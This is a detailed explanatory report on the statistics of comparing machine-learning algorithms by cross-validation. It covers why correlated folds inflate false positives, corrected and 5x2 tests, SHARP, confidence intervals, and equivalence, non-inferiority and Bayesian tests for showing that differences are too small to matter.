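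1. Draw a random sample of between 100 and 2,000 cases from a large dataset. They used four datasets, covering handwritten digits, brain scans, forest types and metabolic pathways.
2. Make two copies of the sample. In each copy, shuffle the labels of the same fraction of cases, from 10% to 100%, but choose the cases and shuffle them independently.
3. Run the same learning algorithm on both copies, with the same cross-validation folds, and test whether the scores differ.
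4. Repeat with new samples that do not overlap the earlier ones, typically 100 times, and count the significant results.

The two models differ because they were trained on different wrong labels, but neither has an advantage on average. A good test at the 0.05 level should therefore give a significant result no more than 5% of the time. Combining the datasets, sample sizes, noise levels and three ways of choosing the algorithm's settings gave 420 scenarios.

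With a single run of ten-fold cross-validation, the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test both had an average false positive rate of about 19%. The rate was clearly above 5% in roughly 64% of the scenarios. Repeating the cross-validation 30 times and entering all 300 differences into the test raised the average to 77%, and the test failed in every scenario. With more repetitions, the average approached 100%.

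The variance formula accounts for both numbers. If every pair of scores had a correlation of 0.13, a t-test would have a false positive rate of about 19% with ten scores and about 77% with 300 (author's own calculation, assuming normal scores). Real correlations vary between scenarios and between pairs of scores, so 0.13 is only a rough summary. Dietterich's highest rate for ten folds, about 10%, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.05. His results are compatible with those of Zeng and colleagues because the size of the problem depends on the data and the algorithms.

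Averaging within each fold before testing reduces false positives, though it still leaves too many. On the metabolic-pathway data, Zeng and colleagues also ran the t-test on the individual cases from one ten-fold run, without averaging them by fold, and the false positive rate rose from 24% to 38%.

### How the number of folds changes the p-value

A researcher can change a p-value without collecting more data by choosing a different number of folds or repetitions. In *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*, Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues measured how much this matters, using three collections of brain scans. The tasks were to recognise Alzheimer's disease, recognise autism, and tell boys from girls at age nine or ten.

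They created pairs of equally good models by a different method. In each cross-validation round, they trained one logistic regression, which gives each brain measurement a weight. They added a random set of numbers to the weights to make one model and subtracted the same numbers to make the other. They kept the numbers the same throughout a cross-validation and drew new ones 100 times for each combination of the number of folds and repetitions.

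In the data from children, going from one repetition to ten raised the share of significant paired t-tests by 49 percentage points on average. Going from two folds to 50 raised it by 7 points. In the other two datasets, p-values also fell with more folds and more repetitions.

Not all of these significant results are strictly false positives. Adding and subtracting random numbers gives neither model an advantage on average, but a particular set of numbers may make one model slightly better, and that advantage persists through every fold. The experiment is still informative because repeating the cross-validation changes the p-value substantially without adding any evidence about new patients.

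Jafrasteh and colleagues also compared five ordinary classifiers, using four tests and 25 combinations of folds and repetitions, or 100 analyses for each pair of classifiers. They warn that researchers who want a significant difference could search for an analysis that gives one. Researchers who want to find no difference could do the same. On the children's data, a support vector machine averaged 72% accuracy and a method based on the five most similar cases averaged 59%. Yet at least one of the 100 analyses found this 13-point gap non-significant, and the same was true of every other pair. One likely reason is that a paired t-test on a single two-fold run has only two differences, so t must exceed 12.7 to be significant.

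For researchers with only one dataset, Jafrasteh and colleagues suggest always using McNemar's test or DeLong's test, which compares two AUCs, because their results depended less on the number of folds. That would leave researchers less room to pick the analysis that gives the result they want, but a test can give consistent results and still produce too many false positives. On the forest data, Zeng and colleagues found that DeLong's test had a false positive rate of 21% for a single ten-fold run, compared with 13% for the paired t-test.

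### Why a non-significant result is still weak

If a test that produces false positives 14% of the time still finds no significant difference between A and B, that seems to be better evidence of equality than the same result from a stricter test.

Dietterich recommends the t-test on ten folds when the goal is to be confident that two algorithms do not differ, because it had the highest power of the tests he compared. This is reasonable advice for choosing between tests on the same data, since a non-significant result means more when the test was more likely to find a difference. But the most powerful of these tests may still have low power. On the letter-recognition task, the tests with acceptable false positive rates detected a difference of ten points or more only about a third of the time.

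Correlated folds raise the false positive rate because the mean difference between two algorithms is noisier than the test assumes. The extra noise can cause a false positive by pushing the mean difference away from zero when the algorithms perform equally well, but it can just as easily push it towards zero and hide a real difference. Deliberately raising the significance level from 0.05 to 0.14 also produces more false positives, but it increases power and leaves the precision of the data unchanged.

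The odds formula for non-significant results shows the effect. Replacing 0.95 with the test's real chance of a non-significant result when there is no difference gives a multiplier of

$$\frac{1-\text{false positive rate}}{1-\text{power}}.$$

Suppose again that A's true lead is 2 points and that the visible standard deviation between folds is typically 2 points. With independent folds, the power was 40%, and a non-significant result raised the probability of no difference from 50% to 61%. With a correlation of 0.2 between folds, the false positive rate rises to 14% and the power to 42%, and a non-significant result raises the probability to 60%. With a correlation of 0.5, the false positive rate is 32% and the power 48%, and the probability rises to only 56%. As correlation makes false positives more frequent, a non-significant result becomes weaker evidence of no difference.

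The error harms a claim of equality most through the confidence interval, because the claim depends on ruling out large differences. Suppose a doctor would care about a lead of 5 points or more. The usual interval for A and B, from −0.5 to 4.5 points, appears to exclude such a lead. But if the correlation is 0.2, that interval is too narrow, and intervals calculated this way contain the true difference only 86% of the time instead of 95%. The correct interval, from −1.7 to 5.7, leaves a 5-point lead possible. In simulations, Zeng and colleagues also found that intervals from tests that ignored the dependence contained the true difference far less than 95% of the time.

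## Do corrected tests make a non-significant result informative?

Several tests account for the correlation between folds and produce far fewer false positives than the ordinary t-test. But they also miss more real differences, so a non-significant result from a corrected test is, if anything, weaker evidence that two algorithms perform equally well.

### The corrected resampled t-test

Nadeau and Bengio's correction, published in 2003, keeps the mean difference as it is and enlarges the standard error. Where the ordinary paired t-test multiplies the variance s² by 1/k, the corrected test adds a second term:

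$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{k}+\dfrac{n_{\text{test}}}{n_{\text{train}}}}}$$

Algorithms A and B differed by 3, 1, 4, −1 and 3 points on five folds, with 400 photographs for training and 100 for testing in each fold. The correction raises the variance multiplier from 0.20 to 0.20 + 100/400 = 0.45, which lowers t from 2.24 to 1.49. The corrected p-value is 0.21 and the interval runs from −1.7 to 5.7 points, the same results as assuming a between-fold correlation of 0.2.

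They match because the correction assumes that the correlation equals the share of the data in each test set, here 100/500, or 0.2. Nadeau and Bengio designed the correction for repeated random splits, whose test sets overlap. If the fitted models did not depend on their training data, this overlap would be the only source of correlation, and the correlation would be exactly 0.2.

Zeng and colleagues object that real correlations also depend on the algorithms and the data. The argument fits ordinary k-fold cross-validation even less well, because the test folds don't overlap. There, 0.2 is a convenient guess that may be too high or too low.

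The correction has a much larger effect when researchers repeat cross-validation many times. The scikit-learn tutorial *Statistical comparison of models using grid search* compares two versions of a support vector machine on 100 simulated points. Ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation give 100 differences in AUC. The ordinary test gives t = 2.61 and a one-sided p-value of 0.005, while the corrected test gives t = 0.75 and p = 0.227. The tutorial warns that the corrected result does not show that the two versions perform equally well.

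The correction is for correlation between the differences on separate folds, but the tutorial justifies it by noting that some folds are hard for both models. That reason is misleading because pairing already deals with shared difficulty.

In simulations by Zeng and colleagues, the corrected test's false positive rate was clearly above 5% in 19% of scenarios with five folds and 44% with ten. In a differently built second set of simulations, the test controlled the rate. They also describe a common misuse of the test, in which researchers average the fold scores within each repetition and enter only the averages. Those averages are more strongly correlated than individual fold scores, so the correction is too small for them.

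### Five repetitions of two-fold cross-validation

Dietterich's 5×2 t-test reduces the overlap between training sets. It works as follows:

1. Shuffle the 500 photographs and divide them into two halves.
2. Train both algorithms on one half and test them on the other, then swap the halves. This gives two differences between the algorithms.
3. Square the gap between those two differences and halve it, to estimate their variance.
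4. Repeat with four new shuffles and average the five variance estimates.
5. Divide the first difference from the first shuffle by the square root of that average, and compare the result with the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

Suppose the five pairs of differences are 3 and 1, 4 and 0, 1 and 3, 2 and 2, and 3 and 1. The variance estimates are 2, 8, 2, 0 and 2, which average 2.8. Then t = 3/√2.8 = 1.79 and p is about 0.13.

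The weakness is in step 5, which uses only one of the ten differences to estimate A's lead. If the shuffle that gave differences of 4 and 0 had come first, p would have been 0.06 with the 4 in the numerator and 1 with the 0, even though the ten differences would have been the same.

Alpaydin's combined F-test, from 1999, uses all ten. It adds up their squares and divides by twice the sum of the variance estimates:

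$$F=\frac{\sum_{r=1}^{5}\left(d_{r1}^2+d_{r2}^2\right)}{2\sum_{r=1}^{5}s_r^2}$$

Here $d_{r1}$ and $d_{r2}$ are the two differences from shuffle r, and $s_r^2$ is the variance estimate from step 3. In the example, F is 54/28 = 1.93, which with 10 and 5 degrees of freedom gives a p of about 0.24, whatever the order of the shuffles.

Zeng and colleagues found that both tests controlled false positives and that the F version had more power. The t version's 95% intervals were so wide that they contained the true difference almost 100% of the time. Both tests also compare classifiers trained on 250 photographs, but a researcher with 500 will probably train the final classifier on all of them.

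### A McNemar's test for ten correlated tables

Random halves from different shuffles sometimes overlap heavily. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Block-regularized 5 × 2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms*, prevent this by cutting the dataset into eight equal blocks and building each half from four of them. They choose the combinations so that training sets from different repetitions always share two blocks, a quarter of the data.

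The ten rounds of training and testing produce ten McNemar tables. Yang and colleagues average them and then multiply the average counts by

$$\frac{10}{1+\rho_1+8\rho_2},$$

where ρ₁ is the correlation between the two rounds of one repetition and ρ₂ the correlation between rounds of different repetitions. If all ten rounds were independent, the multiplier would be 10. Yang and colleagues set both correlations to 0.5, which gives 1.82, so ten rounds count as less than two independent ones.

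Suppose that, on average, A gets 12 of the 250 test photographs right that B gets wrong, and B gets 7 right that A gets wrong. The scaled counts are 21.8 and 12.7, and the chi-square test with continuity correction gives a p-value of about 0.17. Treating the ten tables as independent would give counts of 120 and 70 and a p-value of about 0.0004.

The value of 0.5 is deliberately cautious. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlations for 21 pairs of algorithms on each of 29 datasets, and most were below 0.5. But they measured how often two models disagreed, and the correlation for how much better one model performed than the other could be different. They report that their test had the highest power among the tests with acceptable false positive rates, but they could not compare it with SHARP, which did not yet exist.

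### Estimating the correlation with SHARP

A researcher cannot tell from one cross-validation run how correlated its folds are. SHARP, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2026, addresses this by dividing the photographs at random into two halves and running a separate k-fold cross-validation inside each, which gives one average lead per half. The researcher then repeats this with new random halves, for example 60 times.

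Two leads from the same split share no photographs, so they are independent, and the gap between them reflects the full variance σ² of a half's lead. Leads from different splits share photographs, have a correlation ρ, and therefore tend to lie closer together. Comparing the two kinds of gap shows how large ρ is. With J splits, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar d)=\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{2J}+\frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

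SHARP controlled false positives in nearly all of the 420 scenarios, and its 95% intervals contained the true difference about 96% of the time. To measure power, Zeng and colleagues compared models trained on correct labels with models trained on partly or fully shuffled labels. SHARP with five folds detected the difference more often than any other valid test they tried, and its average power was 27.8 percentage points higher than that of the 5×2 t-test. The corrected t-test had nearly as much power as SHARP, and matched it in the second set of simulations. Many of the differences between models were very large, so SHARP's advantage over the 5×2 t-test may not be the same for two good algorithms whose performance differs by a point or two.

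SHARP's main drawback is that it leaves less data for training. With 500 photographs and five folds in each half, it trains each classifier on only 200, whereas ordinary five-fold cross-validation would use 400. The algorithm that is better with 200 may not be better with 400. Eve and colleagues found that one image network, DenseNet121, was more accurate with 24 or 80 training images, while another, MobileNetV2, was more accurate with 240 or 400. With 300 images in total, ordinary five-fold cross-validation would train them on 240 and SHARP on 120, which might be few enough to reverse the order. Zeng and colleagues therefore recommend SHARP by default but consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative, especially for small datasets.

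| Test | Training photographs (of 500) | Treatment of correlation | False positive rate on Yang and colleagues' five tasks | Results from Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected resampled t-test, five folds | 400 | Assumes 0.2 | 0% to 7.5% (with 15 random splits) | Power close to SHARP; too many false positives in some scenarios |
| 5×2 t-test | 250 | Limits overlap between training sets | 3.4% to 8.4% | False positives controlled; low power |
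| Combined 5×2 F-test | 250 | Limits overlap between training sets | 1.0% to 6.0% | False positives controlled; more power than the 5×2 t-test, less than SHARP |
| Block-regularised McNemar's test | 250 | Assumes 0.5 | 0.5% to 2.5% | Not tested |
| SHARP, five folds | 200 | Estimates it from the data | Not tested | False positives controlled; highest power |

### Real differences that the corrected test missed

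Eve and colleagues measured how often the corrected t-test detects differences known to exist. They trained DenseNet121, MobileNetV2 and WideResNet101_2 to recognise cancer in tissue scans. The datasets had 30, 100, 300, 500 or 800 images, and each random split used 80% for training and 20% for testing. They repeated everything with 50 random seeds.

Eve and colleagues tested all the trained networks on another 244,912 images to establish which network was really better. On this reference set, the networks differed significantly in 14 of 15 comparisons (three pairs of networks at five dataset sizes). They then ran the corrected t-test on the small datasets alone, as an ordinary researcher would have to, using between 2 and 20 splits.

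With 20 splits, nine of the 14 real differences were not significant in any of the 50 runs. The true leads in those nine comparisons ranged from 0.3 to 5.9 percentage points. The largest lead, 6.7 points for DenseNet121 over WideResNet101_2 with 100 images, was significant in only 6% of runs. The highest rate was 32%, for the same two networks with 800 images.

The next table shows MobileNetV2's lead over WideResNet101_2. The third column gives the share of runs in which MobileNetV2 had the higher average over 20 splits, and the last column gives the share in which its lead was significant under the corrected test.

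| Images in the dataset | True lead (points) | Average ranked the networks correctly | Corrected test was significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1.8 | 56% | 0% |
| 100 | 5.9 | 96% | 0% |
| 300 | 3.4 | 100% | 0% |
| 500 | 3.9 | 100% | 10% |
| 800 | 4.0 | 100% | 26% |

With 300 images, MobileNetV2 was ahead in all 50 runs, but the difference was never significant. A reader who saw any one of these runs and took non-significance to mean equal performance would have been wrong.

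Eve and colleagues also compared each network with itself, using different splits from the same run. The test was significant in less than 3% of these comparisons on average, so it did not produce too many false positives.

In the 300-image comparison, the correction was probably too severe. The average had the right sign in all 50 runs, so it probably has the right sign at least 93% of the time. If so, a test with an accurate standard error would have been significant in roughly 30% or more of runs, whereas the corrected test was significant in none (author's own calculation from the published percentages, using a normal approximation). In many of Zeng and colleagues' scenarios, the correction was too lenient. Errors in both directions are to be expected when a test fixes the correlation in advance.

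### Why more splits do not help

When each test set holds a fifth of the data, the corrected test multiplies s² by 1/k + 0.25, where k is the number of splits. Adding splits shrinks only the 1/k term. With five splits, a lead must be about 1.9 times the standard deviation between splits to be significant at the 0.05 level. With 20 splits the threshold is about 1.1 times, and it never falls below about 1.0 times, however many splits are used.

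That standard deviation is large when the dataset is small. With 30 images, each test set has six, so one extra error changes a score by 17 percentage points. In experiments, Eve and colleagues found no clear increase in statistical power beyond about five to ten splits.

The limit is partly an artefact of the formula, but some such limit has to exist because the splits all reuse the same images. O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, explain why. Each item in a dataset affects a cross-validation estimate in two ways, once when it tests a model and again when it helps to train other models. For k-fold cross-validation on n items, they show that the variance of the estimate is approximately

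$$\frac{\sigma_V^2+\sigma_T^2+2\gamma}{n}.$$

Here $\sigma_V^2$ is the variance of an item's effect through testing, $\sigma_T^2$ is the variance of its effect through training, and γ is the covariance between the two effects. The formula assumes that joint effects of several items are small. It does not contain the number of folds or repetitions, so at a given training size a researcher can reduce the variance it gives only by collecting more data.

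Independent random splits add a second source of variance because chance determines how often each item is used for testing. Using more splits does remove this added variance.

### When cross-validation intervals are valid

Cross-validation also causes problems for confidence intervals, which a researcher might prefer because a non-significant p-value gives so little information. Even for a single algorithm, Bates and colleagues found cases in which the usual interval missed the true error two to three times as often as it should.

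They propose nested cross-validation, which measures the uncertainty more directly. The researcher holds out one fold, cross-validates on the remaining folds, and compares that estimate with the error on the held-out fold. The gap between them reflects both the error of the cross-validation estimate and the sampling noise in the held-out fold. Averaging the squared gap over many splits and subtracting the estimated variance of the noise gives an estimate of the mean squared error of cross-validation. *Confidence intervals for the Cox model test error from cross-validation* (2022) adapts the method to a standard model for survival times.

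A simpler confidence interval is available for the average error of the k models that were actually fitted, rather than the algorithm's average error over all possible training sets. In *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, Bayle, Janson and colleagues (2020) prove that their interval becomes accurate as the dataset grows, provided that the algorithm is stable, meaning roughly that replacing one training item barely changes its losses. They also provide a test for comparing two algorithms, which requires the comparison itself to be stable.

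That extra condition can fail even when both algorithms are stable. Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, show this with the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. They compared two Lassos with slightly different settings on simulated data with ten inputs, six of them irrelevant. The intervals for a single Lasso's error were accurate, but those for the difference between the two were much too narrow, and increasing the dataset from 100 to 100,000 cases did not fix them.

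The validity of the interval depends on the ratio

$$r=\frac{n\,\gamma_{\text{loss}}}{\sigma^2}.$$

Here $\gamma_{\text{loss}}$ measures how much the difference in loss changes when one of the n training items is replaced, and σ² measures how much the expected difference varies between test items. The proof of validity requires r to approach zero as n grows. But as two similar algorithms learn from more data, their predictions become nearly identical, and σ² approaches zero. For the two Lassos, $\gamma_{\text{loss}}$ shrinks too slowly for the proof to apply, and r grows at least as fast as √n.

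The failure is not universal, since ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients without setting them to zero, gave stable comparisons in the same paper's simulations. The failure still matters for claims of equality, because researchers most want to call algorithms equivalent when they are nearly identical, and an interval that is too narrow makes such a claim look better supported than it is.

Bayle and colleagues offer a safer interval that requires only that each algorithm be stable on its own. The researcher calculates a 97.5% interval for each algorithm, then finds the lowest and highest differences the two intervals allow. In the skin example, treating the 500 photographs as independent, these intervals run from about 84.7% to 91.3% for A and from 82.5% to 89.5% for B. The interval for A's lead therefore runs from −4.7 points (84.7 − 89.5) to 8.7 points (91.3 − 82.5), with both differences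 calculated before rounding. This is much wider than the corrected t-test's interval, partly because it ignores that both algorithms classified the same photographs.

### What a non-significant corrected result is worth

None of these methods makes a non-significant difference between the folds of a single model informative. They all compare two algorithms or estimate an error rate. A test between one model's folds checks whether the folds have equal expected scores, which random splitting already guarantees.

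Suppose we compare two algorithms on five folds, the standard deviation between folds is typically 2 points, and the correlation really is 0.2, as the correction assumes. Relative to the ordinary t-test, the correction reduces the false positive rate from 14% to 5%, but it also raises the chance of missing a true 2-point lead from 58% to 79%.

If a lead and no lead are equally likely beforehand, a non-significant result from the ordinary test raises the probability of no lead to 60%, while one from the corrected test raises it to only 55%. The correction adds no information about A and B because it uses the same five differences. It only sets a higher threshold for significance, so more real leads produce non-significant results.

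The corrected interval is more useful than the verdict, because it shows how large a lead the data still allow.

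## What would count as evidence that a difference is too small to matter?

An experiment can show that the difference between two algorithms' expected accuracies is smaller than a stated size, but not that it is exactly zero, because some tiny difference will always fit the data just as well. The researcher has to state that size first, then try to reject the hypothesis that the difference is at least that large.

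### Two one-sided tests

Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, a guide for psychologists, traces the method to drug research, where a company may want to show that a cheaper drug works as well as an existing one. The usual procedure consists of two one-sided tests:

1. Before seeing the data, choose an equivalence margin m, the largest difference that would not matter in practice.
2. Test the null hypothesis that A's lead over B is m or more.
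3. Test the null hypothesis that A's lead is −m or less, meaning that B is ahead by at least m.
4. Claim equivalence only if both tests reject at the 0.05 level.

With $\bar d$ for the mean difference and SE for its standard error, the two statistics are

$$t_U=\frac{\bar d-m}{\text{SE}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad t_L=\frac{\bar d+m}{\text{SE}}.$$

To show equivalence, the observed difference must be far enough below the margin m, and far enough above −m, for both one-sided tests to reject. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −m and m. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its own tail. The risk of wrongly claiming equivalence is still at most 5%, since the true difference can't lie beyond both margins at once.

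An equivalence test assumes that the difference is large enough to matter and requires evidence against that assumption, which a small, noisy experiment will usually fail to provide. In an ordinary test, the starting assumption is that there is no difference, so the same lack of evidence tends to leave that conclusion in place.

On the five skin folds, A's mean lead was 2 points, with a corrected standard error of 1.34 points. With 4 degrees of freedom, the 90% interval extends 2.13 standard errors on either side of the mean, from −0.9 to 4.9 points.

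Suppose the researcher had fixed a margin of 3 points. One test rejects a lead of 3 points or more for B (p = 0.01), but the other does not reject such a lead for A (p = 0.25), so the researcher cannot claim equivalence. The ordinary corrected test was not significant either (p = 0.21). Lakens calls this outcome "undetermined" because the data show neither a difference nor the absence of one that matters. With a margin of 5 points, the larger p-value would be 0.045 and the researcher could claim equivalence.

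In the other two combinations, the difference is significant. It can be too large for equivalence, or it can still lie within the margin, as often happens with very large test sets.

Leaving out the correction makes equivalence too easy to claim. The uncorrected 90% interval, from 0.1 to 3.9 points, would fall within a 4-point margin that the corrected interval exceeds. If the between-fold correlation is 0.2 and the true lead equals the margin, the uncorrected procedure would produce a false finding of equivalence about 11% of the time instead of 5%.

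With five folds, the method is also unlikely to show that two algorithms are equivalent, even when they are. If the standard deviation between folds is 2 points, the corrected interval extends 2.9 points either side of the mean, so the researcher couldn't show equivalence within 2 points even if A and B had tied on average. If the algorithms really were equally accurate, with the same typical spread and a correlation of 0.2, the researcher could show equivalence within 3 points only about 30% of the time.

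### Where a margin comes from

The best margins are based on the practical consequences of a difference. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives an example from back pain research. Patients mark their pain on a 100-millimetre line, and researchers treat 9 millimetres as the smallest difference that matters because that is roughly where patients begin to describe themselves as "slightly better" rather than "equal". For the skin classifier, a doctor could ask how many extra errors per 1,000 patients would be acceptable in exchange for a program that runs on a phone. If the answer is 10, the margin is 1 percentage point.

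Machine-learning researchers often have no such answer and argue from the scale of the scores instead. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point scale of translation quality. It justifies this margin by the spread of the scores (3 points is about 0.2 standard deviations) and by how closely human annotators agree. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points because the gap between its best group of models and the next was 30 to 48 points. Five points is small compared with that gap, but a user might still care about a 5-point difference. Both papers also report results for other margins, so readers can apply their own.

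Lakens suggests, as a fallback, that researchers with neither a theory nor a practical threshold set the margin at the smallest difference they could reliably detect with the sample they can collect. Lakens acknowledges that this supports only a limited claim. A researcher with few data will get a very large margin, which at least makes it obvious how little the experiment can rule out.

Researchers have to choose the margin before they see the results, whatever its source. A and B would pass with any margin above 4.9 points. A researcher who looks at the interval and then chooses 5 has run a test that could not fail, because some margin is wide enough to contain any finite interval.

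*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows how much a finding of equivalence can depend on a small change in the margin. It compares the loss (lower means better prediction) of language models that differ in how they route text between their internal components. Five of ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with 0.03. The paper also includes a negative control, a model with a different kind of router that should fail the equivalence test. Its 90% interval, from −0.041 to −0.025, extends beyond the 0.03 margin but falls within 0.05, the widest of the three margins reported. A margin of 0.05 is therefore too wide to distinguish the control from the other models.

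Developers who compress language models by storing their weights less precisely often announce that accuracy has hardly changed. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) examined 16 such published claims and found that none had stated a numerical margin in advance. Too little data was a less common problem. Eleven claims gave enough information to be checked roughly against a margin of 2 points, and ten of those had used enough test items by Singh's formula.

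Singh's count shows the danger of taking margins from results. At one stage Singh used each source's largest reported difference as its margin, which raised the number of undersized evaluations from one to five. Singh later withdrew that reading because those differences were measured results, not standards anyone had set, and the count returned to one.

### When only one direction matters

Often the only concern is whether the new model is worse. A hospital replacing model A with a cheaper model B, for example, needs to know only that B is not much worse. A non-inferiority test checks this, using just one of the two one-sided tests that make up an equivalence test.

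With a 3-point margin, the hospital could conclude that B is non-inferior only if the upper limit of A's lead were below 3 points. It is 4.9, so B's non-inferiority is unproven. The lower limit of A's lead is −0.9, so the same five differences show that A is no more than 1 point worse than B (p = 0.045), although they do not show that A is better.

Non-inferiority tests are common in medicine, including in trials of AI. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial in which AI helped radiologists read breast scans. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each scan, which is the standard procedure. The outcome was interval cancers, which appear between one screening and the next. There were 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the comparison group (The ASCO Post, *Interval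 Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*), and the rates were 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 respectively (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026).

Those figures correspond to about 82 and 93 cancers, a ratio of 0.88 with a 95% interval from about 0.65 to 1.18 (author's own calculation from the published rates and group sizes). An ordinary test would find no significant difference, but that alone would be little evidence of safety. The finding of non-inferiority rests on the interval's upper limit, which means the data are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 18%. Even with more than 100,000 women, the trial could not narrow the interval much further, because interval cancers are rare.

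### A probability of practical equivalence

Two one-sided tests can support a claim of equal performance, so the scikit-learn tutorial is wrong to say that such a claim requires a Bayesian approach. Unlike those tests, though, the Bayesian approach gives a probability that the difference is small.

Corani and Benavoli proposed the Bayesian correlated t-test in 2015. Benavoli, Corani and colleagues (2016), in *Time for a Change*, recommend it for comparing two classifiers by cross-validation on one dataset. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the researcher believed about the true lead μ before the experiment, and updates it with the fold differences. With the prior they use, which favours no particular value of μ, the updated distribution is

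$$\mu\mid\text{data}\;\sim\;t_{k-1}\!\left(\bar d,\; s^2\Big(\frac1k+\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\Big)\right),$$

a t distribution centred on the observed mean, where ρ is the assumed correlation between folds. The square root of the second term is the corrected standard error.

The researcher then defines a region of practical equivalence, the Bayesian counterpart of the margin, and calculates three probabilities. With a region of ±1 point, the probability is about 20% that A and B are practically equivalent, 75% that A is better by more than a point, and 4% that B is. Benavoli and colleagues suggest drawing a conclusion when one of the three exceeds 95%, and none does here.

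They applied this rule to five classifiers on 54 datasets, with ten repetitions of ten-fold cross-validation. The corrected t-test found 341 of the resulting 540 comparisons non-significant. Practical equivalence was more than 95% probable in only 74 of those 341 (22%). One pair, two versions of the same decision-tree program, accounts for 40 of the 74, and without it the share falls to 12% (author's own calculation from the published counts).

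In a few cases, the rule also led to the opposite conclusion from the significance test. On a hepatitis dataset, naive Bayes and a more elaborate relative called AODE differed significantly (p = 0.048), but their average accuracies were only 0.2 points apart and nearly all the probability lay within the region.

One objection is that the region is arbitrary. Benavoli and colleagues call 1 point a reasonable choice for classification and accept that other fields may need a different value. But the importance of a point also varies within classification. Losing one adds one error to every 30 for a classifier with 70% accuracy, but doubles the errors for a classifier with 99% accuracy. Widening the region to ±3 points raises the probability of equivalence for A and B from 20% to 74%. The answer, as for any margin, is to fix the region beforehand, for a reason connected with how the model will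 be used.

The prior is a more serious problem with five folds. If the researcher had believed that leads between good classifiers are usually small, and described this with a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same five differences would give a probability of practical equivalence of about 62% instead of 20%. Benavoli and colleagues' neutral prior avoids building in such a belief, and its results agree with those of the corrected t-test. They also show that extreme priors hardly change the results of the related Bayesian signed-rank test, but they used 54 datasets for that test. With five folds, a careful researcher would report the result under more than one prior.

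The third objection is the one that Zeng and colleagues raise against the corrected t-test, that the correlation is unknown, and a Bayesian calculation does not escape it. Benavoli and colleagues note that the best-fitting value of ρ in their model is zero whatever the data, so they assume Nadeau and Bengio's value. The researcher can at least check how much depends on that assumption:

| Assumed correlation | 90% interval for A's lead | A better by more than 1 point | Within 1 point | B better by more than 1 point |
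|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 to 3.9 points | 84% | 15% | 1% |
| 0.2 | −0.9 to 4.9 points | 75% | 20% | 4% |
| 0.5 | −2.7 to 6.7 points | 66% | 21% | 12% |

In this example, raising the assumed correlation from 0.2 to 0.5 barely changes the probability of practical equivalence, but the algorithms no longer meet the 5-point margin. Using SHARP would remove the need to guess the correlation.

### How much data equivalence requires

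A shared test set makes planning simpler than cross-validation does, because each item gives one paired result. Suppose the true accuracies are equal and the two fitted models disagree on a share q of items, in the sense that one is right and the other wrong. For 80% power at the 0.05 level, Lakens's formula becomes

$$n=\frac{(z_{0.05}+z_{0.10})^2\,q}{m^2},$$

where $z_{0.05}=1.645$ and $z_{0.10}=1.282$ cut off the top 5% and 10% of the normal curve. The second value is for 10% rather than 20% because the result can miss on either side, and the permitted 20% risk of failure is split between them.

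In the McNemar example, A and B disagreed on 12 of 200 photographs, or 6%. For a margin of 2 points,

$$n=\frac{(1.645+1.282)^2\times0.06}{0.02^2}\approx1{,}285.$$

The researcher had 200 photographs, and the 90% interval ran from 0.2 to 5.8 points. Detecting a true 2-point difference with the same power would take about 1,170 photographs, so showing equivalence within 2 points takes only slightly more. But halving the margin to 1 point quadruples the number needed to about 5,140. If the margin stays at 2 points but A is really 1 point better, the researcher needs about 3,700, because the true difference is then only 1 point from the margin.

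The number of questions needed to show that two models differ by less than a chosen margin depends on how often they disagree, regardless of how hard the questions are. Singh measured disagreement between compressed language models and their originals. A typical pair disagreed on 14% of questions on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and on 4.8% on GPQA, which is harder. MMLU therefore needs nearly three times as many questions for the same margin. Singh's published requirements are too low because the formula accounts for the chance of failing to rule out a difference in only one direction, and the test must rule out both. When the models are equally accurate, an evaluation of the recommended size would have about 60% power instead of the stated 80%. For MMLU and a margin of 2 percentage points, the requirement should be about 3,000 questions instead of 2,164 (this report's calculation).

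The same reasoning could support a claim about the folds of one model. If two of the five fitted classifiers are each about 88% accurate, the researcher would need about 720 photographs in each fold to show that their true accuracies are within 5 points of each other, assuming the folds are independent. The folds of skin photographs have only 100 each. Showing this for all five classifiers would be harder, because all ten pairs would have to pass the test.

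### Equivalence tests of language models

*NOLLI* (2026) presented a set of logic puzzles in English and Korean and used equivalence tests to check whether language models solve both versions equally well. Its margin was ±10 points, the same tolerance it used to sort puzzles into difficulty levels. In a paired analysis with 900 puzzles per model, all 12 models' scores in the two languages were equivalent within that margin. McNemar's test still found significant differences between the languages for four of the models, none larger than 4.8 points.

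The two findings are compatible, since a gap can be real and still smaller than 10 points. A 10-point margin suits the paper's purpose of checking that translation had not moved puzzles into another difficulty band. Someone choosing a model for Korean users might well care about a 5-point gap and would need a narrower margin.

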